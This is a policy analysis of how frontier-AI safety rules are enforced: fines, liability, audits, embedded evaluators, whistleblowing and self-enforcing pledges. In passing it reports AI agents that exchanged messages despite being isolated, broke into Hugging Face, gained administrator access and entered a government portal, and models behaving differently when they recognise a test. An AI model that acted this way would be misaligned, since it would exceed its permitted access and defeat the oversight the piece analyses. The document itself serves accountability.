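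Shavell showed that the legal standard also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the precaution costs $900 million. Under strict liability, the developer still refuses to take it, because doing so would save only $800 million. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so taking the precaution saves it the entire expected loss of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), more than the precaution costs. If the precaution cost $2 billion, the developer would refuse it under either standard.

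Negligence liability works only if courts can tell what reasonable care is, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators in September 2026 were discussing a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would make developers more likely to pay, but would not increase the amount they are able to pay.

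A developer's valuation overstates how much it could pay. Anthropic's valuation of more than $900 billion is an estimate of what its future profits are worth to investors. A catastrophe would destroy much of that value just as claims came in, and cloud companies with long-term contracts would have claims on the same assets. Shareholders would lose their investment but owe nothing more.

Victims might try to sue someone other than the developer, such as an outside body that had checked its safety practices. The FRONTIER Act would largely prevent this. It would license independent verification organisations to assess the biggest developers, and make those organisations immune from claims over a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury, where the victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the organisation's wilful misconduct caused it. Victims probably lose less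 from this immunity than it seems, because a verification organisation would have far less money than the developer, and few might accept the work without protection.

### Penalties in force and proposed

Large fines are hard to keep in a statute, as New York's RAISE Act shows. The act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million before enforcement began, which brought them closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* still lists the $3 million fine among the act's advances on the California law. New York lawmakers have since proposed a RAISE Act 2.0 that would impose the $1 million and $3 million fines for each day of a violation. A repeat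 violation could then cost $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

California's law concerns risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Its maximum fine is $1 million. The gap is partly justified because the fine punishes a missing report or a broken safety commitment, and victims of an actual disaster would sue separately. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires independent audits. The Paypers compares the California, New York and Illinois laws but gives no maximum fine for Illinois.

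Two bills in the US House of Representatives use daily penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain the means of shutting a model down. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million a day for breaching its main transparency and verification duties, and $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order. It would also displace the closely related state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer would then pay more for a continuing breach than it would under California's law today. State attorneys general could opt in and sue for the main penalties, so enforcement wouldn't depend only on federal lawyers. But a large developer that operates a frontier model without registering would pay only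 $10,000 a day, which is about five seconds of revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year.

Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). The bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). That article appeared on a small trade site and should be treated with some caution.

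Two other U.S. Senate bills set a minimum fine instead. S. 2938 would fine anyone who deploys an advanced AI system without meeting its requirements at least $1 million a day. A bill from Senator Warner would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, and fine them at least $100,000 for each day a model stayed available in violation, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A minimum limits how lenient a judge can be, but the largest developers take in more than $100,000 in revenue a minute.

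None of these bills looked close to passing in September 2026. The House had one week left before its election break, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and President Trump had said that existing powers were adequate.

The EU has the largest fine already in force. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a request to restrict or withdraw a model. Mills reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies on 1 September 2026.

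Article 101, as adopted in 2024, does not let the Commission impose daily penalties on model providers. The omission looks deliberate, because the EU's earlier Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover against large online platforms. The Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, and it could presumably open a second case against a provider that still refused to comply. In each case, the Commission would have to issue separate preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond.

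Comparing these penalties with revenue means relying on press reports, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published audited accounts. In August 2026 Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, based on one unnamed source, that the company had passed this figure by the end of July. A run rate scales recent sales up to a full year, so it exceeds what a growing company earned over the previous twelve months. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. Both figures are uncertain, but an error of 30% would hardly change the comparison.

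| Law or bill | Status | Maximum penalty | Compared with revenue of $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | 0.6%, then 1.7% of each day's revenue |
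| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | No figure in The Paypers' comparison | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order | 1.1%; 11% of each day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order | 0.6%; 5.6% of each day's revenue |
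| Warner, Schatz and Kim bill | Bill | $250,000 per violation per day | 0.14% of each day's revenue |

The EU cap on fines depends on turnover in the previous financial year, and frontier developers have been growing extremely fast. A company whose turnover rose from $10 billion to $65 billion in a year would face a maximum fine of $300 million for a breach in the second year, less than two days of its current revenue. A cap based on current turnover would be $1.95 billion, or eleven days of revenue, which would hurt.

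### Comparing a fine with the profit from a breach

A company's revenue shows roughly whether it would notice a fine, but a company deciding whether to break a rule cares about how much better off the breach would leave it.

Suppose the government suspends a model that brings in $60 million a day and costs $25 million a day to run. If the company obeys, some customers will move to its older models, which will earn an extra $10 million a day in profit. Defying the order is therefore worth 60 − 25 − 10, or $25 million a day. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million is too low to offset that gain, even if the company is certain to pay it every day. If the model had the same revenue but cost $45 million a day to run, defiance would be worth only $5 million a day, and the same fine would be four times the gain.

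A small fine may be enough to enforce some duties. Publishing a safety framework costs a large developer very little, so the threat of a $1 million fine gives it a decent reason to publish on time. But if honestly reporting a serious incident would take 1% off a developer's $900 billion valuation, hiding the incident is worth $9 billion to shareholders. A developer that secretly uses a banned model for research may gain no revenue, only a lead over its rivals, but that lead can outweigh any of these fines.

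The Kill Switch Act's list of factors for setting a penalty includes the gravity and duration of the violation and the company's culpability, record and good faith, but not what the company gained from the violation. Officials could consider that gain under the last item, "any other factor that justice may require", but an express mention of profit would be better.

### How delay weakens a fine

Fines come some time after a violation. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to give reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty, and the bill sets no deadline for either. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would have to sue in a federal court in Washington. A useful provision bars the developer from reopening the validity of a final order in that case, so the court would mainly have to decide whether the developer had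 violated the order.

Appeals can take much longer than the original case. In May 2009 the European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market position. Intel challenged the decision in the EU courts, which annulled the fine in 2022. The Commission lost its last appeal in October 2024, more than 15 years after the original decision, though in 2023 it had imposed a new fine of €376 million for part of the same conduct.

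A developer that can earn 20% a year on its money would need to set aside only about $400 million today to pay a $1 billion fine in five years. It may also expect a settlement or a friendlier government before then. Delay weakens the fine further if the breach gives the developer a lasting lead, because the developer can pay the fine from the resulting profits.

### What other sanctions add

Daily penalties partly address the problem of delay, because the fine keeps growing during litigation. They give the developer a continuing reason to end an ongoing breach, such as serving a suspended model, but do little about a false statement or a training run that has already finished. A developer may also treat a fixed daily penalty as an operating expense. If defiance is worth $25 million a day and the penalty is $20 million, the developer gains $5 million for every day it continues.

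Disgorgement, an order to hand over the profits of a breach, scales with what the developer gained. On its own it cannot deter a developer that has a chance of escaping it, because one that is caught loses only its gain. It has to be added to a fine, and even then it may not be enough. For the developer in the earlier example that skips outside testing, adding disgorgement of its $400 million gain to the fine raises the left side of the compliance condition to 0.2 × 1,400 + 50 = 330, which is still below 400.

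Disgorgement is also difficult when the gain is knowledge. American regulators have sometimes taken away the product itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A frontier developer could delete a model too, but its staff would still know how they had trained it.

A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. The FRONTIER Act's prison term, which could come with a fine of up to $1 million, would also apply to anyone who wilfully directs someone else to breach an emergency order. PYMNTS reports that New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. If the law punishes false certification, this makes it harder for an executive to claim that nobody had told them about a problem.

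Personal liability is less suitable when a model causes harm on its own. British financial regulation makes individual senior managers responsible for controlling risks. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that such rules assume people can foresee and control risks, and that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions. An executive who keeps a model running after an order to stop it has made a clear choice, so the threat of prison is fair. It is much harder to show that the same executive should have foreseen an unusual failure during a test.

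An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. Courts normally grant an injunction only after the government proves that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The FRONTIER Act would remove this requirement for emergency orders and let the court act when a developer is about to violate one. These changes are valuable because a judge can keep increasing the penalties for contempt until the company obeys.

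In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation plan it had agreed to. The fine began at $100 and doubled every day. An appeals court capped it at $1 million a day, and the city council gave in that September as the fines threatened to force large layoffs. Against a developer with $65 billion in revenue, a fine that began at $1 million and doubled daily would reach $256 million on the ninth day, well above a day's revenue. No fixed sum in the American bills comes near this. The judge had also fined individual council members who voted against the plan, but in *Spallone v. United States* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled that he should first have seen whether fining the city was enough.

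Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly, because the insurer can pay damages that the developer can't. If the insurer can observe how careful the developer is, it can charge less for good security and more for bad, so the developer pays for risks it would otherwise ignore. If the insurer can't tell, every developer pays the same premium and has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened is also mostly guesswork. And insurance rarely covers deliberate wrongdoing, so it is of little use against a developer that defies an order.

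Nuclear power offers a model for how much insurance to require. American operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared fund, which raises the total to about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But $16 billion would cover little of a $500 billion catastrophe, and there are too few frontier developers to spread the cost widely.

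### Objections to very large penalties

Very large penalties can discourage things that governments want companies to do. A developer that fears ruin for an honest mistake may delay a useful model, keep it out of one country or make it refuse harmless requests. The danger is greatest when the rule is vague, since even a careful company can't be sure that it has complied. Severe penalties for minor breaches can also weaken the deterrent against serious ones. If late paperwork and defying a shutdown order both cost 10% of turnover, a developer already facing a fine for late paperwork has less to lose by defying the order. The separate penalty tiers in the two House bills are sensible for this reason.

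Courts may also refuse to impose the full amount. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids a fine grossly out of proportion to the offence. In 1994 the Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines that a Virginia judge had imposed on a mineworkers' union, because they amounted to criminal punishment and the union had not had a jury trial. Judges who think a penalty is too harsh can also demand stronger proof before finding a violation. If raising a fine from $1 billion to $3 billion reduces the chance of paying it from 20% to 6%, the expected fine falls from $200 million to $180 million.

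The most serious problem for AI rules is concealment, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of paying for a breach, and can halve this by spending $100 million on hiding it. With a $300 million fine, hiding the breach would save only $60 million on average, which is less than it costs. With a $1 billion fine, it would save $200 million, so the company has a reason to hide the breach. The larger fine still raises the average cost of a breach from $120 million to $300 million, including the money spent on hiding it, but the regulator finds half as many breaches. For a dangerous model, learning about the problem early may be worth more than the extra deterrence.

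Lower fines for companies that report their own violations reduce this temptation. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider whether a company had voluntarily disclosed a violation, but it doesn't set the size of the reduction, so a company couldn't know in advance how much it would save by coming forward.

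## Finding out whether a rule has been broken

A developer that expects nobody to notice a breach has little reason to fear the fine. Rearranging the compliance condition gives the lowest chance of a sanction that still deters:

p = (G − L) / S

Suppose a breach is worth $10 million to a developer and L is zero. With a fine of $1 million, p would have to be 10, but a probability can't exceed 1, so no rate of inspection is enough. With a fine of $20 million, p must be 0.5, so the regulator must catch and punish half of all violations. If the developer would also lose $4 million in other ways, the p needed with the $20 million fine falls to 0.3.

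To have a 0.5 chance of penalising a breach, a regulator has to inspect much more than half of what a developer does, because some inspections miss the breach and some cases fail in court. If inspectors find 80% of the breaches in the conduct they examine and the regulator wins 80% of its cases, they must examine about 78% of the relevant conduct. No tax authority could examine that much, but an AI regulator might, since so few companies train frontier models that it could keep staff at every one of them. However, the developer largely decides what those staff see, which is a harder problem than examining enough conduct.

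### What developers report about themselves

Frontier AI laws rely first on developers to report their own incidents. The EU deadlines below come from a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Law, code or bill | Status | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
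| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A short reporting deadline helps little if the developer is slow to discover the incident. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI could have reported the incident as late as 23 July, ten days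 after the attack ended, and still met the deadline.

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the attack, and nothing in this timeline shows that the company hid it. Yet about 1,200 agents that it meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, and some gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A law that requires only reports rewards poor monitoring, because a developer can't report what its monitoring misses.

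In another incident, the delay between discovery and reporting was longer. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline even if it had found out on 31 August, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had found out on or after 26 August. The American laws and bills in the table would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because they direct reports to American authorities.

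The developer also makes the first decision about what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not count. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, which is an improvement, but doesn't define "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. His claim is an allegation, and much of the argument will presumably be over which of the 80 incidents count.

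The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they and the department agreed on another schedule. The developer would write both the risk assessment and the summary. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers the reports that developers publish when they release a model, but not these summaries or incident reports. Federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, so an outright lie would still be risky. It would be much harder to prosecute a developer for leaving out an awkward test that nobody had asked about.

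### Questions a developer must answer

A regulator that can demand information can ask about subjects the developer hasn't chosen to report on. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information or face a fine. If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access can include source code.

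Since its first requests on 1 September, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents. According to press reports summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November, it was still gathering information.

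These are good questions, but a developer can answer them all honestly and still leave out a great deal. The number of incidents it reports depends on how closely it monitored its models and what it counts as an incident. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also covers, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but they have identified a real gap. Until the Commission uses Article 92, it is mostly comparing a company's statements with one another.

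### Audits and verification organisations

Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2027, which the California and New York laws do not require. The FRONTIER Act would replace that requirement with two federal checks.

Each year, an auditor would decide whether each large developer had substantially followed its own published safety framework. A developer would count as large if it had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous 36 months. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. A developer could pass more easily if its framework made only vague commitments. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the audit's value would depend heavily on how specific those were.

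Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. It would judge whether the framework and the company's monitoring and safeguards were good enough, and could examine internal use as well as public release. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

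The organisation would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the organisation would have another seven to say whether that was enough. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. This would supply some of the information needed for an emergency order, which is otherwise the weakest part of that power.

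The developer would choose the organisation and presumably pay it, so an organisation that wants its contract renewed would have a reason to be lenient. The bill's verification section sets no fee and doesn't repeat the audit clause's ban on payment tied to results, although the department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had a central body assign and pay the auditors of polluting factories, with random checks on their work. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Congress could copy this arrangement for AI fairly easily.

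The bill uses the threat of losing the licence to counter an organisation's wish to please its client. The department would have to revoke the licence if an organisation misled officials about its methods, failed to follow them, let them become obsolete, neglected its duties or lost its independence from the industry. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is a clever rule because an organisation that stays silent about a problem risks its licence. It may also encourage long reports that list every conceivable flaw.

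The threat of revoking a licence will be weak if only one or two organisations can do the work, since revocation would leave developers with nobody to assess them. The bill seems to allow for a shortage, because its assessment duty would not begin until a year after the department licensed an organisation able to take on a client.

Auditors also depend on evidence that others can't inspect. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own research tests and a survey of how staff use its models. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep it out of the report.

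MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the "Frontier AI Auditing" framework, which defines four levels of assurance and treats deep access as necessary for a credible audit. On similar reasoning, the FRONTIER Act requires verification organisations to describe any material limit on what they could see. But access can't make up for weak tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

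### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The idea is attractive for rules on training and internal use because an embedded evaluator can notice something unexpected and ask a colleague about it, while a visiting auditor works from a list of documents.

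The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and the talks covered having company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

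Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or competitors.

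Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is a paid contractor and has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could lose the partnership.

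OpenAI's version, which it set out on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It has signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR is studying misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards.
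- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics object most to the limits on talking with staff. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

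In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most serious omission for enforcement, because an evaluator may learn a lot about a model's behaviour without learning whether the company skipped a required test.

Some of the terms are better than the criticism suggests. If Apollo Research learns something from an employee, it can publish it only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. But if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know where OpenAI had declined to answer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

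Inspectors may also have too little time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and another outside researcher had six days in total at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. A developer could hinder an inspection while granting every request, by providing more material than the inspectors have time to review.

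All these arrangements are private contracts, and the White House accord that encourages them is voluntary. A company can decline to renew the contract of an evaluator it finds too demanding, and a regulator could do nothing about it.

### Why training and internal use are harder to check

A company that controls the conditions of a test can cheat on it, as Volkswagen did. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by using portable equipment to measure emissions from ordinary cars as they were driven. Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

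An AI model might pass a safety test because it recognises the test, even if its developer is honest. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Keeping the questions secret at least stops a developer from training a model to answer them. MINT Research describes an evaluation in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

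The Volkswagen researchers could succeed because anyone could obtain the car, just as anyone can open an account and test a public model. Outsiders can test an internal model only if the developer gives them access. The developer also chooses which version an evaluator receives, and staff may be using a different one by the following week.

Tests before release may also miss failures that appear during long internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave a model built for long tasks to a limited group of its staff and saw failures that its existing tests had not detected. The company suspended access and designed new tests. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but no outsider could have discovered it, and a less candid company might have kept quiet.

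Records held by others can fill part of the gap. A power meter or a cloud company's usage data can show that a training run took place, and the developer can't easily edit either. But neither shows whether the developer tested the resulting model or what its staff did with it. Victims also have records. Hugging Face detected the July attack from its own, but it took information from OpenAI to establish whose agents were involved.

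When a developer uses a model internally, the best evidence is usually the developer's own logs, and it matters who selects the logs to inspect. Suppose a company used a banned model on five of the 180 days before an inspection. An inspector who picks 30 days at random has about a 60% chance of including at least one of the five. If the company picks the days, the chance is roughly zero. A useful rule would require complete logs that the company's staff can't alter, and would let the inspector choose which days to check.

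### Employees, rewards and leniency

Employees can see things that meters don't record, and they may know that the logs are incomplete. New York's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the RAISE Act, and her office has encouraged AI workers to submit complaints, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not require the Commerce Department to review reports unless they came from developers.

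Suppose 50 people know about a breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one of them reports it. If a reward or better legal protection raises each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report rises to 78%. A company can respond by telling fewer people. If only five know, the chance falls to 14%, even at the higher rate, but this secrecy also limits the company, because five people can't do much with a frontier model.

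Employees don't decide independently whether to report, because they all see what happens to a colleague who speaks. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, such fear could simultaneously make every employee less likely to report.

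Rewards could offset some of the risk informants take. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A single violation of California's SB 53 would not qualify, because the fine can't exceed $1 million. At the same rates, a penalty of $1 million a day for 100 days would bring an informant $10 million to $30 million, which might persuade someone with valuable company shares to come forward. Rewards would also attract weak complaints, and the regulator would need staff to sort through them.

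Leniency for self-reporting works only if silence is already risky. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and has a 20% chance of having to pay it. Staying silent costs $20 million on average. If reporting the breach halves the fine, the company would pay $50 million by reporting, so it stays silent. If informants raise the chance of punishment to 60%, silence costs $60 million on average and reporting is cheaper. In general, reporting saves money only if the share of the fine the company would still owe is smaller than its chance of being punished if it stays silent.

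American antitrust officials make leniency more effective by giving immunity only to the first member of a cartel to confess, so each member fears that another will confess first. A developer acting alone has no partners who might confess, but its employees could report it. If the company loses its penalty discount for self-reporting once an informant has come forward, it has to report before any of its staff do to get the discount.

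The discount could lead a company to plan a breach and then confess, because it cuts the expected cost of breaking the rule from $60 million to $50 million in the example with informants. A regulator can prevent this by refusing leniency for breaches that senior managers ordered and by making every company that reports give up what it gained.

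## Pledges, bonds and conditional licences

Frontier developers have made many safety promises that no authority can enforce. In one of the best known, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026. The theory of repeated games explains fairly well why such promises fail when the reward for getting ahead is large. It also suggests making the developer deposit something valuable in advance, or depend on something it would lose by breaking its promise, so that a breach costs it money without a prosecution.

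### Why a firm would keep an unenforced promise

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), the economist Lester Telser studied agreements that no outsider enforces. A party leaves such an agreement only when the immediate gain from leaving exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by staying. In a later chapter with the same title (1987), Telser added that the parties themselves decide whether someone has broken the terms, and that the only remedy is to end the agreement. Nobody estimates damages or asks whether the breach was deliberate.

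Suppose two developers each promise not to train a larger model until both have finished certain safety tests. In each period, say a year, each developer either keeps the promise or breaks it. Three payoffs matter:

- R (reward) is what each developer earns in a period when both keep the promise.
- T (temptation) is what a developer earns in a period when it breaks the promise and its rival keeps it.
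- P (punishment) is what each developer earns in a period when both break it. This capital P is unrelated to p, the chance of a sanction.

Once either developer breaks the promise, the agreement ends and both earn P from then on. The developers care less about distant profits than about immediate ones. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar due next period is worth today. It equals 1/(1 + r), where r is the return a firm can earn on its money, as Georges explains in the lecture notes *Cooperation in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. A firm that can earn 20% a year has a discount factor of about 0.83.

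A developer that keeps the promise earns R in every period. One that breaks it earns T once and P ever after, which is worth as much as a steady income of (1 − δ)T + δP. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives an example with R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, which makes the threshold (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Even a firm that could double its money every year would have just enough reason to keep the promise.

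Now suppose getting ahead brings a much larger prize, so T = 20 while the other payoffs stay the same. The threshold rises to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or about 0.89. Any firm that can earn more than about 12% a year on its money now breaks the promise, including the firm earning 20%, which would have kept it when the prize was smaller.

This is the earlier compliance condition without a sanction. The gain from a breach, G, is T − R, and the loss without a prosecution, L, is the value of the cooperation that the breach destroys. For the firm earning 20%, the loss is 10 in both examples, while the gain is 2 in the first and 17 in the second.

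The threshold rises further when breaches are hard to detect. A developer that can train in secret for two periods collects T twice before its rival reacts, which raises the first threshold from 0.5 to 0.71 and the second from 0.89 to 0.95. The discount factor must also reflect the chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason, since *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) treats it as the probability that the interaction continues. If the firm earning 20% also expects a one-in-five chance of such a collapse each year, its effective discount factor is only 0.67.

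A known final round is worse still, because nobody can punish a breach in it. Both firms therefore break the promise in that round, which removes the reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start. A developer that expects the next generation of models to settle the race is close to this position. The formula also assumes that a firm that cheats falls back to P. If its lead lasts and keeps earning it more than R, no discount factor will make it keep the promise.

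Both developers have to be patient enough to keep their promises, but neither knows how patient the other is. A patient developer may therefore break its promise because it suspects that its rival is about to. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) examines when cooperation survives this uncertainty.

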